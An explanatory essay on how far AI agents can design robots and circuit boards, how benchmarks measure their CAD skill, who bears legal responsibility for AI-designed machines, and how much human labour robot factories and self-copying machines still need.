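The RoboBuilder agents used bricks that someone had already designed to fit together. An agent that draws its own parts has to leave room for a screwdriver, choose screws of the right length and find a path for the cables. Earlier systems such as RobotDesignGPT (Sontakke, Kumar and Ha, 2026) generate robot designs with models that can interpret images. In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cite RobotDesignGPT and ask whether such a design is ready to build.

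Researchers asked four OpenAI models to design a small four-limbed robot shaped like a gorilla, with two motors in each limb. Each model received a reference picture, two movements the robot had to perform, CAD files and specifications for the motors, and official examples of how to assemble them. The researchers found the examples important because they helped the models work out how to connect parts rather than just place them where they looked right.

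The researchers then ran 23 checks on one design from each model:

| Kind of check | Checks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and assembly | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Strength and mechanics | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Movement | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra did far better than the other models, although one design from each is a small sample. For example, it put the mounting holes in the right places, while the upper arm of GPT-5.5's robot ran into the torso.

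GPT-6 Astra failed eight checks, and all the other models also failed those eight. They covered the fit between parts, access for tools, screw connections, unwanted contact between parts at rest, clearance during movement, accuracy of movement, strength under load and cable routing. Many of these determine whether a technician can assemble the robot and whether it survives use. For instance, by the researchers' formula, a 2-millimetre screw needs a hole more than 2.85 millimetres wide to guarantee a fit despite all the small errors in printing and assembly.

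People corrected the remaining faults by hand before printing the gorilla. Li and colleagues call the result an "agent-generated" robot, which reasonably describes where the body plan and most of the geometry came from. Any claim that the robot demonstrates design autonomy must make an exception for these repairs, which are one of the eight kinds of human input.

*From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026) describes how another agent, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, designed a circuit board in about two hours. The board, which has no moving parts, receives and amplifies signals from navigation satellites. The engineer never operated the design software. Instead, the agent used code to control three professional programs: CST, which simulates electromagnetic fields; ADS, which simulates circuits; and KiCad, which lays out boards.

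The engineer's main input was a detailed specification. The board could be at most 120 millimetres square, with two layers of copper, and had to take its power through the signal cable. Two named distributors had to stock every component. The specification set limits for signal strength, noise and stability, and specified which transistor to use, one the engineer knew from earlier work. The board also had to carry the text "fully designed and optimized by an LLM" (a large language model). The agent also had two short guides to operating the simulators, which agents had written in earlier sessions.

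Within those limits, the agent made real engineering decisions. It simulated the antenna on ordinary circuit-board material, found that it would radiate only 28% of the power, and switched to a more expensive material that raised the figure to 78%. When one measure of antenna quality stayed at the permitted limit, the agent ran a separate simulation to rule out the feed line as the cause. It then solved the problem by adjusting two dimensions together instead of one at a time. It also read the transistor's data sheet, found that its own circuit exceeded the maximum voltage, and redesigned that part without being asked by the engineer.

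The engineer changed the requirements once, asking partway through for a filter against mobile-phone and Wi-Fi signals. The agent compared the available filters and added one. In simulation, the filter improved the board's rejection of unwanted signals by 41 to 51 decibels but raised its noise figure from 0.77 to 1.69 decibels. The board still met the specification, because the 1-decibel noise limit applied only to the amplifier. Somebody had to judge that the better rejection was worth the added noise, which a list of requirements could not have settled.

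The engineer's reviews of the layout also caught faults that the automatic checks had passed. At one junction, the simulation had four copper lines meeting in a cross, while the board had three meeting in a T. The agent corrected the simulation to match the board. It also squared off the rounded ends of some lines and cut the corner off a sharp bend at the engineer's request. The first circuit diagram was correct but almost unreadable, with components in a grid and no wires drawn between them, so the engineer had to ask for a conventional one before doing a proper review.

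All the performance figures for the board come from simulation. Heinrichs and colleagues wrote that the prototype had not yet been built or measured. That is a serious reservation after what happened to the first 15 brick robots, although the comparison is not exact, because engineers have long used programs like CST and ADS professionally, while the first RoboBuilder simulator was new and nobody had checked it against real robots.

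AI was already being used to design electronics. Heinrichs and colleagues mention programs that design radio chips by reinforcement learning, and language-model agents that take digital chips through layout to the final files for the factory. Those projects needed specially built software, but the antenna agent was a general programming assistant. It could use the design tools because they already accepted commands written as code.

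### Could these machines run themselves?

Agents had a large part in designing all of these machines, but few of them have any operational autonomy. The RoboBuilder robots ran timed programs, which made them automated by the ISO definition and only slightly autonomous by Antsaklis's. Nobody steered them, but a person had to put each one at the start of its course and retrieve it afterwards.

Most of the FunCADBench mechanisms are even less autonomous. Someone has to turn the handle of the winch or squeeze the tongs, so they are tools and belong in the same cell of the earlier table as a bicycle with an AI-designed frame. The alarm clock would have been a simple exception, since it has to go off by itself.

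The gorilla robot is a stronger example because Li and colleagues had an agent create its control programs as well as its body. The agent wrote a sample movement, trained a control program to imitate it by reinforcement learning, and watched the result in simulation. If the robot fell over, the agent could change the movement, the rewards or both. It revised the movement in 11 of 19 tasks, which were spread across four robots. In one simulated handstand, the robot swung its lower legs outwards and lost its balance, so the agent revised the movement to fold them inwards before tipping the body up.

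The printed gorilla walked and waved a hand using programs trained entirely in simulation. Programs of this kind respond to the measured positions and speeds of the joints, so the robot did some sensing and adjusting itself. But it depended on an external power supply and a desktop computer. It could not decide where to walk or when to wave, and the demonstrations do not show how it would cope with a cluttered floor.

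These limits come partly from how researchers set the tasks. RoboBuilder's rules banned sensors, and Nehme and colleagues list robots with sensors and feedback as future work. An agent that can write a timed program can probably write one that reads a distance sensor. But feedback would add a source of simulation error, because the simulator would have to reproduce what the sensors detect as well as how the robot moves.

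### Two readings of the results

One interpretation of these studies is that engineers now only have to specify and review machines. Heinrichs and colleagues argue for a version of this, in which the engineer "moves up" from operating the tools to specifying, deciding and verifying. Their agent did work that would normally involve an antenna designer, a circuit designer, a layout specialist and a buyer. The RoboBuilder agents likewise chose the mechanism, placed every part, wrote the control program and often diagnosed their own failures.

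A junior engineer's board would start from the same kind of specification and go through the same inspection, which is the best argument for this reading. Most of what the antenna engineer did would therefore not count against the AI in the earlier comparison with a human team.

The other reading is that the tasks are small and the reviews are indispensable. The antenna board has 18 electrical connections. A typical passing brick robot has 114 pieces and crosses one obstacle. Agents did much worse when they had to satisfy many demands at once, as every commercial product must. Without the reviews, the antenna's simulation would not have matched the board, and the gorilla would have gone to the printer with eight failed checks.

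A specification can also contain many design decisions. The antenna engineer prescribed a transistor, which narrowed the choice of circuits before the agent started. Heinrichs and colleagues describe this as a deliberate way to reduce the number of possible solutions. They also say their method needs an engineer who can judge whether intermediate results are plausible. A restaurant owner who wanted a delivery robot could not have written that specification or found the mismatched junction.

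Progress between models partly supports the first reading. GPT-6 Astra passed almost four times as many checks on its gorilla as GPT-5.5, and Heinrichs and colleagues say that only models released since early to mid-2026 can reliably work with engineering tools for hours. Yet every model failed the same eight checks. These may be harder, or the models may have received too little information about them. Giving an agent the results of all 23 checks and letting it revise would help show which explanation is right, since full results made such a difference in FunCADBench.

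Within narrow limits, AI can already design machines autonomously. Without a mechanical engineer, Opus 5.5 chose the concept and worked out the details for a brick robot that crosses a single easy obstacle. Eight of its ten first designs at that level worked when people built them. People also supplied the task, the parts, the rules, the basic simulator and some measurements. Claiming the same autonomy for the design of a delivery robot would require different evidence, because none of these agents designed a machine that had to do a varied job outdoors for months.

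None of the four studies reports how a human team performed with the same parts, tools and time. Without that comparison, a first-build success rate of 75% at the easiest level is hard to judge, since human engineers' first prototypes can fail too. An agent may not need to match human engineers on the first attempt if it can try again cheaply.

Repeated testing is more practical when robots are quick to build and their failures are harmless. People spent an estimated 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing the 135 RoboBuilder robots, or less than two hours each on average. That is quick enough for a team to build a robot, film its failure and ask for another design. A delivery robot with custom-moulded parts might take months to rebuild, and a failure on the pavement could injure someone.

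## From a prototype to a product that may be sold

A delivery robot that completes one trial route is a working prototype. Before a company can put hundreds of such robots on the pavement, its engineers have to deal with everything the trial left out.

Turning a prototype into a product begins with completing the requirements, which at the prototype stage may cover little more than the main task. Somebody has to decide what the robot does if its battery dies in the middle of a road, how loud it can be at night, and how a firefighter switches it off. The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), counts transport, dismantling and scrapping as parts of a machine's lifetime, so a team selling in Europe has to consider those stages too.

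No factory makes every part exactly to size, so engineers give each dimension a tolerance, the amount by which it may vary. Suppose five parts in a row hold the battery in place, and each can be up to 0.2 millimetres too long or too short. In the worst case all five errors add up. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and engineers often use a smaller statistical estimate:

$$5 \times 0.2 = 1.0\ \text{mm}, \qquad \sqrt{5 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.45\ \text{mm}$$

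Someone building a single prototype can file down a part that doesn't fit, but a factory making 2,000 robots needs a battery slot design that works in nearly all of them without letting the battery rattle. Parts also change size as they wear. A hinge that closes properly on the first day may sag after 20,000 openings, so engineers use a test rig to open one that many times.

Design for manufacture means changing parts so that a factory can make them cheaply and consistently. For example, a 3D printer can make a bracket with a hollow core, but a simple two-part mould can't. Design for assembly makes the parts easier to put together. If every screw in the robot is the same length, a technician can't fit one of the wrong length.

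In a hazard analysis, the team lists the ways the robot could hurt someone and estimates how likely and severe each injury would be. The list must include foreseeable misuse, such as a child riding on the lid. Engineers try to remove each hazard, then guard against what remains, and rely on warnings only as a last resort. A laboratory may also soak the robot, shake it and overcharge its battery, following published standards so that another laboratory could repeat the tests.

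The team documents all this in drawings, test reports, instructions and a record of its safety decisions. It needs these documents again when something changes. If a supplier stops making one of the motors, an engineer has to work out which earlier tests the replacement makes invalid.

### A guard that meets its drawing

Suppose the delivery robot has a motorised lid, with a plastic guard beside the hinge. The drawing allows a gap of up to 5 millimetres between the guard and the closed lid, to keep fingers out. An inspector measures 4 millimetres, and the guard passes verification. But the gap widens to 30 millimetres when the lid opens. A customer rests her hand there while she lifts out her meal, and the lid closes on a timer and traps her fingers against the guard.

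The guard meets its requirement, but the requirement covers only a closed lid. The team could discover this through validation, by watching a range of customers collect their food. It might then require the gap to stay below 5 millimetres at every angle, or the motor to stop when it meets slight resistance, and verify the new design against the new requirement.

An AI agent that received the original drawing could design the guard, measure it and correctly report a pass. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 agent systems for chip design, makes the related point that an agent's own success doesn't establish that the next stage can accept its work. Tool checks or human review have to supply that evidence. A tool can compare a circuit with its specification, but learning where customers put their hands requires observing them or having good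 records of how people have behaved around similar machines.

A language model might well suggest the trapped hand if asked to list hazards, since safety literature describes many such accidents. The main tests of AI engineering measure how well models satisfy requirements that the testers have already written, not whether they can suggest hazards.

### How well models do the engineering

A CAD file for a product has to keep working when engineers change it. *CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested this on 300 parts. Eight models had to write a program for each part from a description and pictures, and separately had to make one change to an existing CAD file. In another 120 tasks, they had to work out how two parts join and move. The models had one attempt at each task.

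| Test | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| The program produces a valid solid part | 13% | 58% |
| The part also meets the stated requirements | 5% | 30% |
| The part stays correct when one dimension changes | 6% | 41% |
| An edit makes the requested change and no other | 59% | 72% |
| Strength and stiffness match a reference part | 27% | 46% |
| A joint has the right type, position and movement | 8% | 16% |

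Models were much better at editing a part than creating one, but how well they edited depended on how the part was built. For parts from one of the two source libraries, edits worked in 247 of 248 cases when the part was a single independent body. When the part had several bodies, or features that joined or cut into one another, 40% to 46% of edits worked.

To test strength, the researchers used finite element analysis, which divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how forces pass between them. They applied the same loads to the model's part and to a reference part. In one generated flange, a program wrongly tied the ring of bolt holes and the base of a cone to the flange's radius. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals instead of 1.15. Checking only the default size could miss this fault.

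These figures probably understate what the best agents can do now. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are several versions old, and the models could not test and revise their work. But the manufacturing checks were simple, such as whether walls were at least 1 millimetre thick. Singh and colleagues don't claim to certify that a factory could make the parts, and their source files often lacked materials, tolerances and operating conditions.

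Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, set agents a harder test, Hephaestus-CCX, with 50 engineering briefs, 30 of them for products with several parts. One brief is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. The driver's helmet position must not move more than 25 millimetres in specified crashes, and the frame must withstand at least 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling. A program checks the geometry and the results of finite element analysis against every such requirement.

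Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, made 400 first attempts, and none met all the requirements of its brief. After one round of feedback, one of the 400 revised designs met them all. In a longer run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief and averaged 68 minutes per brief. It fully met 9 of the 50 briefs and satisfied 60.5% of the requirements on average.

Some of those nine passes came from real engineering. One steel column was too slender at first, and the agent turned it into a braced box that could carry the load. In three other cases, the design mostly had the right physics, and the agent only had to correct labels or data that the checker needed. The zero passes on first attempts therefore partly reflect bookkeeping errors, which an engineer might fix in minutes.

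The briefs also contained the numerical limits that a product team would often have to work out itself. Son and colleagues judged the designs by geometry and simulation, without a physical test like the one the first RoboBuilder robots failed.

AssemBench tests whether models can describe a complete assembly. In *ASSEMCAD*, Dong, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 120 mechanical assemblies from a public library and asked models to recreate them from text. GPT-5.5 wrote programs that ran in 95 cases, and a language-model judge found the intended structure in 80. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 102 that ran, but the judge accepted the structure of only one. A second judge, which compared pictures, rated Claude's assemblies only slightly below GPT-5.5's. Claude's score of one in 120 may therefore reflect how it organised its code as well as how the parts fitted.

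The researchers' own system, AssemCAD, produced 107 programs that ran and 105 with the intended structure. It makes a language model first list the parts and connections, and justify each connection with one of 62 engineering rules. An ordinary program then positions the parts and checks for collisions. Dong and colleagues call the results "production-ready", but they note in a footnote that the term does not cover full optimisation for materials, tolerances or manufacturing processes. They discarded 60 of 139 candidate rules because those rules concerned manufacturing.

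*Parametric CAD Bench v3*, by Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) of the AI company gNucleus, provides the best evidence on newer models. It tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks in a full CAD program, and scored each result for its shape and named dimensions. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61%. When reconstructing parts from engineering drawings, it averaged 85%, compared with 63% for the previous version, Opus 5.

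Progress was slower on tasks that required an agent to build a part and then a modified version. The best system averaged 44%, and every system scored zero on five of the 30 tasks. This is a serious weakness in product development, where engineers may revise a part many times after it first works. The scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates, and Chen and colleagues did not test assemblies, strength or readiness for manufacture.

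None of the four benchmarks tests hazard analysis, wear or validation with users, so a model could get full marks on all of them and still design a safety guard that traps a hand.

### Who answers for the machine

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most powered assemblies with moving parts, and a delivery robot fits that description. Machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt, which is one reason a university can test an AI-designed robot with much less paperwork than a company needs to sell it.

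The legal duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. The definition on EUR-Lex covers "any natural or legal person" who makes the machine, or "has those products designed or manufactured", and sells it under their own name. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and be sued. An AI system is neither, so a company that has an AI design its robot is still the manufacturer.

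The manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet the regulation's safety requirements and compile a technical file. It must also show that the machine meets those requirements, a process called conformity assessment, which the manufacturer can do itself for most machines. Someone then signs a declaration on the manufacturer's behalf, and the machine can carry the CE mark.

An outside body must take part in the assessment of six higher-risk categories. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. One such component might be a learned system that decides when the delivery robot should brake for a pedestrian. CEMA, which represents the European farm-machinery industry, explains in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that the risk assessment for self-evolving machines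 must consider how they will behave after sale. The machine must also store data about the decisions its safety software makes.

These provisions concern the AI inside a machine. If an AI designed a robot's chassis but the robot's braking system used conventional software, the chassis would not put the robot in the self-evolving category.

The detailed rules for AI in machinery are still changing. Under the EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission must write those requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Until the supporting technical standards are ready, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must still assess risks using current standards, and take account of the state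 of science and technology to avoid liability.

A design can also change after sale. The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that makes further protection necessary by creating a new hazard or increasing a risk. If a fleet owner's AI agent raised the robots' top speed, that might be a substantial modification. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it.

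If a robot injures someone, a separate law governs compensation. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal publication, explains that "product" now includes software and digital manufacturing files, and that providers of AI systems can be liable like makers of physical goods. A company that sold an AI-generated file for printing the guard could therefore face a claim, as could the company that sold the robot. It is less clear whether the developer of a general-purpose model would also be liable, because a court would have to decide whether the AI system was defective or had merely produced a bad design for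 a customer who should have checked it.

In the United States, product liability comes mostly from state law, and each state licenses engineers. Plans for structures such as bridges and large buildings generally need the seal of a licensed engineer who prepared the work or was in charge of it. Most states have an "industrial exemption", which lets a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence. A delivery company would probably need a licensed engineer for the structure of a new depot but not for the robots inside it.

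### A person, an engineer or a team

People who say the law will keep engineers in their jobs could mean that the law requires a responsible person or firm, a human engineer, or a whole engineering team.

The European texts require a responsible person or firm. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the liability directive, like the Machinery Regulation, defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person.

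The case for a mandatory human engineer is much weaker. The EU definition of a manufacturer does not mention qualifications, and the person who signs the declaration could be a manager. American rules require a human engineer for sealed plans, but usually not for factory products. In the EU's higher-risk categories, the outside body that assesses the machine must have qualified technical staff, so human experts take part in the approval. However, the regulation does not require the manufacturer to employ a human designer.

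Neither the EU definition nor the American licensing rules require an engineering team. A company with one employee can be a manufacturer, and one licensed engineer can seal a drawing.

A restaurant owner could therefore found a company, have an AI design a delivery robot and sell it under her own name if it met the safety requirements. But she would be responsible for a risk assessment that she might not be able to judge. If the robot's lid trapped a customer's hand, the customer could claim compensation without proving that the owner had been careless. She therefore has a strong reason to pay someone who can find such faults before the robot is sold. She would need that person less only if AI could check the robot as reliably as an engineer.

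## Human work in making robots and printing presses

Even if the restaurant owner has a checked design for her delivery robot, somebody or something still has to make the motors, mould the shell, fit the wiring and test each finished robot. A factory of robots might do all of that without people, but something would have to make those robots too.

Engineers who study this problem use "closure" to mean the share of its parts, materials, energy and labour that a production system supplies itself. A factory with complete closure could build a copy of itself without outside help. A bakery has almost no closure, because it makes bread but not the ovens it needs.

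### Machines that copy themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. The NASA report *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his machine as surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts and following instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. When it has joined all the right parts into a new machine, it copies the tape into that machine and switches it on.

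This machine does all of its own assembly but makes none of its parts, so its closure depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann pointed out that sufficiently complex parts would make the problem trivial. The NASA team gives the example of a robot that duplicates itself just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

The team met in the summer of 1980 to study a factory that would mine the Moon, make its own parts and build copies of itself, starting from a "seed" of 100 tons. It considered closure, or self-sufficiency, separately for matter, energy and information. For example, a lunar factory that took its orders from controllers on Earth would lack full closure of information even if it made all its own parts. For each kind of closure, the team asked whether the factory could make everything it needed, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

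Filling one gap can open another. A factory that wants to make its own screws needs a screw-making machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with $n$ kinds of part, and making each kind requires machinery that adds $r$ new kinds on average. The additions need machinery too, so the total is:

$$n + nr + nr^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-r} \qquad \text{if } r < 1$$

With 1,000 kinds of part and $r = 0.5$, the factory ends up with 2,000 kinds. With $r = 0.9$, it ends up with 10,000, and if $r$ is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The NASA team argued that the list must be finite because the world's industry already makes all its own machines. But that industry includes people, and the team did not know how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

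The last few per cent of closure can take far more raw material than the rest. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own structure. For three possible mixes of materials, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply over 90% of what the factory needed. Supplying everything would take 45 kilograms for the simplest mix, which used 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one based on American industry, which used 84.

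The team therefore suggested that a lunar factory might import the last 5% to 10% from Earth. These imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", might include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, also starts below full closure. People would first operate the lunar equipment remotely, and the industry would move towards autonomy and full closure over about 20 years.

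### RepRap

The best-known attempt at a self-copying machine on Earth is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath invented to print its own plastic parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that the first copy worked as well as its parent. On 29 May 2008, the copy printed its first part, a belt tensioner that it needed, in about 20 minutes.

People assemble RepRap's printed parts, as its designers intended. Jones and colleagues observe that machines can make objects accurately and tirelessly but struggle with handling tasks a small child could do. They compare RepRap to clover, which relies on bees for pollination and gives them nectar. The owner assembles a new printer, which then makes useful household objects for the owner.

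Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps and related machines by 2010, but could not tell how many had been made with other RepRaps. Copying worked, but Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) reports that hardly any owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs less.

RepRap also shows how much a closure figure depends on the method of counting. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, found that the first version made 48% of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners were 73% of all the parts, so including them lowers the figure to 13% (48% of the remaining 27%). A builder could raise it to nearly 48% by gluing the printer together instead, even though the printer would be making hardly anything more.

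Printed parts made up 48% of both versions by number, but a smaller share by mass. The first version weighed 14 kilograms and contained 1,200 millilitres of printed plastic, and the second weighed 7 kilograms and contained 1,110. At about 1.24 grams per millilitre, the plastic made up at most 11% of the first machine's mass and 20% of the second's. The share by mass rose because the second version mainly saved weight in parts that the printer could not make.

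At 15 millilitres an hour, printing the plastic for the second version takes 74 hours, mostly unattended, but people have to assemble the machine. A Hackaday writer spent a weekend building a printer of this family with two experienced members of the project. A full count of labour would also include the people who made the motors, drew the copper wire and transported the materials.

| Measure of closure | First RepRap | Second RepRap |
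|---|---|---|
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% | 48% |
| Mass | At most 11% | At most 20% |
| Assembly labour | None | None |

Sells thought that new print heads for resin, metal and flexible plastic could eventually raise the share of parts the printer could make to 94%. The other 6% would include the motors, some of the electronics, the cables and the heating element, which the printer needs to move and to melt material.

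### Fewer workers and no workers

Most factories use automation to produce more with each worker, and complete closure is not their aim. If automation removes a share $a$ of the human hours that go into a machine, the output per worker is multiplied by:

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Suppose a delivery robot takes 20 hours of human work, and a worker puts in 1,600 hours a year:

| Share of hours removed | Hours per robot | Robots per worker per year | Workers needed for a million robots a year |
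|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 12,500 |
| 90% | 2 | 800 | 1,250 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 8,000 | 125 |

Going from 90% to 99% saves less than two more hours per robot, but it multiplies output per worker by ten again, so small remaining amounts of human work matter a lot to a company's costs. However, a factory that still has to employ 125 people depends on human work.

The share $a$ has to cover the whole supply chain. If final assembly takes 4 of the 20 hours and robots remove 99% of those 4, they remove only 19.8% of the total, and output per worker rises by about a quarter. The assembly hall might look empty while people elsewhere in the supply chain still do the other 16 hours of work.

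Parts can limit output even when labour doesn't. If each robot needs $n_i$ units of part $i$, and $S_i$ units are available each year, the number of robots $Q$ cannot exceed the smallest of these ratios:

$$Q \le \min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

A factory that makes 99% of its robots' parts, a closure of 99% by number of parts, still can't finish a robot without the other 1%. If each delivery robot needs four wheel motors and suppliers can deliver only 6,000 a year, the factory can finish at most 1,500 robots a year, however many of the other parts it makes. The Information, a technology news site, reported a similar shortage in October 2025, saying that Tesla had a stock of Optimus bodies that still lacked hands and forearms.

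### A humanoid's route through the factory

UBTECH, a Chinese robot company, started production at a humanoid factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026), the line can finish a robot every 10 minutes and 10,000 a year.

Going by those two figures, the line does not have to run day and night. Ten thousand robots at 10 minutes each take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. A line running around the clock at this pace would finish over 52,000 a year. The Latvian news site Mixnews points out that the 10 minutes is the interval between finished robots, and that each robot may spend far longer in the factory.

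UBTECH's own Cruzr Y1 and S2 robots unload parts from pallets, stack them and carry them to the assembly stations, according to Phonandroid's *Des robots fabriquent des robots dans cette usine chinoise* ("Robots make robots in this Chinese factory"). Human operators share final assembly with collaborative robot arms, which are built to work safely near people.

NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of testing and an inspection from all sides. At one robot every 10 minutes, at least 24 robots must be under test at any moment. Driverless vehicles move goods around the site, and an automated storage area holds 112 finished machines in 65 square metres.

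People therefore work in the hall, and UBTECH has not said how much of the work its robots do without them. Loading and carrying are the clearest cases of robots making robots. UBTECH also claims that one of the robot models, the Walker S2, can change one of its two batteries by itself in about three minutes while the other keeps it running, but according to Mixnews, people still have to maintain and repair it.

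The factory also depends on many other factories. A vice-president of UBTECH told the Global Times that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult unless the company gave up its cost advantage. He credited that supply chain partly to the engineers and scientists China had accumulated over 10 to 20 years. The Liuzhou factory therefore has limited closure, since it assembles humanoids from parts that other factories supply.

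City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a similar job in more detail. In a workshop at the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng, 15 Kuavo humanoids load parts at 15 workstations. At first their hands could not hold the parts steadily, so people adjusted the grip force and the software over about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused further problems that had not appeared in the laboratory.

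A Kuavo humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part. A skilled worker takes about 15 seconds, and a fixed robot arm can take as little as 10. The humanoids succeed more than 98% of the time. At a 98% success rate, a robot that makes about 96 attempts an hour would fail about twice an hour, and 15 robots would fail about 29 times. If a person had to fix each failure, they would have to intervene about every two minutes.

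ZhaoFeng has a reason to accept this. A fixed arm is faster, but a small factory that often switches products would have to adapt the arm for each new one, and such factories usually load their machines by hand. City News Service expects that humanoids won't do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least another eight years. Mixnews describes another simple loading job, in which a Figure 02 humanoid from Figure AI placed metal parts for welding at BMW's American plant in Spartanburg. The robot contributed to more than 30,000 cars in ten months of 2025.

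Figure AI announced its BotQ factory in March 2025. It said the first line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and that its robots would help to build others. Much of the gain in production speed came from redesigning parts for moulding and casting, because many had been cut individually from metal. Some parts that had taken more than a week to machine then took under 20 seconds to make. Engineers did the redesign once, before production started, so it adds very little to the hours of human work per robot.

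Another Chinese company, AgiBot, announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025. It also ran a warehouse in Shanghai where people steered humanoid robots through chores such as folding T-shirts, to record movements for training the robots' software. A count of factory workers could easily miss this labour.

Companies often announce how fast an assembly line runs, but this reveals little about how many people work on it. Xinhua's *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026) reports that the consumer-robot company PrimeBOT produces robots at four times Liuzhou's pace. PrimeBOT might have achieved this with better machines, simpler robots or more people.

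### Factories with the lights off

A "dark" or "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the factory floor. The usual example is FANUC, a Japanese company that uses its own industrial robots to build more of them. In an often-repeated 2003 article, the magazine Business 2.0 reported that one FANUC plant made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for as long as 30 days.

The plant can run this long without help because engineers have removed nearly everything unexpected, as they did for the caged welding robot. People fill the stores before the run and repair the machines after it. FANUC as a whole employs roughly 10,000 people, including designers, salespeople and repair staff.

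Published headcounts for particular halls are rarer. In 2012 the New York Times visited a Philips factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers. The factory had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in Zhuhai, China. If the two plants had made the same number of the same shavers, $a$ would be $90\%$ and output per worker would be ten times as high in Drachten. The Drachten workers included inspectors at the end of the line.

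A claim that machines run "unattended" therefore applies to a particular period and place. A company can truthfully say it of a night shift in one hall, even if people set up the machines in the afternoon and clear the jams in the morning. The claim would be much stronger if it covered a whole year, including maintenance and a change of product.

### Robots that assemble an AI's design

In the factories above, people designed the product and planned its assembly. In two research systems, an AI model designs an object from a typed request, and robot arms assemble it.

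*Blox-Net* (Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues, 2024) gave the OpenAI model GPT-4o a word such as "giraffe" and a list of 3D-printed blocks. The model chose blocks and their positions, and a simulator dropped the blocks into place one at a time and reported any that moved. The system made ten designs, and GPT-4o compared pictures of them to pick the best. A robot arm with a suction cup then built that design.

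Robots don't place blocks exactly as designed, so the system included a design-for-assembly step. If a block was too close to another or nearly unstable, the program tried other positions up to 15 millimetres away. It discarded those where the block would collide or fall, and moved the block to the average of the rest. These changes are hard to see in the finished object. In 50 attempts at five designs, the robot completed 96% with this step and 28% without it.

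In a separate test, the robot built six other designs of 3 to 10 blocks, ten times each. It completed five of them every time and the sixth, a table, nine times out of ten. After each build, it pressed on a hinged plate that tipped the blocks back into a tray. Some blocks landed in a heap or on the wrong side, and people had to rearrange them.

People moved 7% of the blocks per build for a letter U and 34% for a shelf, or three to four of the shelf's 10 blocks. Goldberg and colleagues claim that the process from word to assembly has "zero human intervention". That is accurate for the building itself when the blocks start out neatly separated, but a small factory that built shelves all day would need someone at the tray to move blocks.

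*Prompt-to-Product* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses LEGO bricks, which lock together and allow much larger structures. A model called BrickGPT designs an object from eight common types of brick, and two robot arms build it. Two arms help because one can hold the structure from below while the other presses a brick onto an overhanging part, which could otherwise break off.

The bricks grip one another by friction, so a program calculates how hard each joint has to work. If $F_T$ is the greatest friction force a joint can provide and $D$ is the greatest force that brick $i$ needs, the brick's stability score is:

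$$s_i = \frac{F_T - D}{F_T}$$

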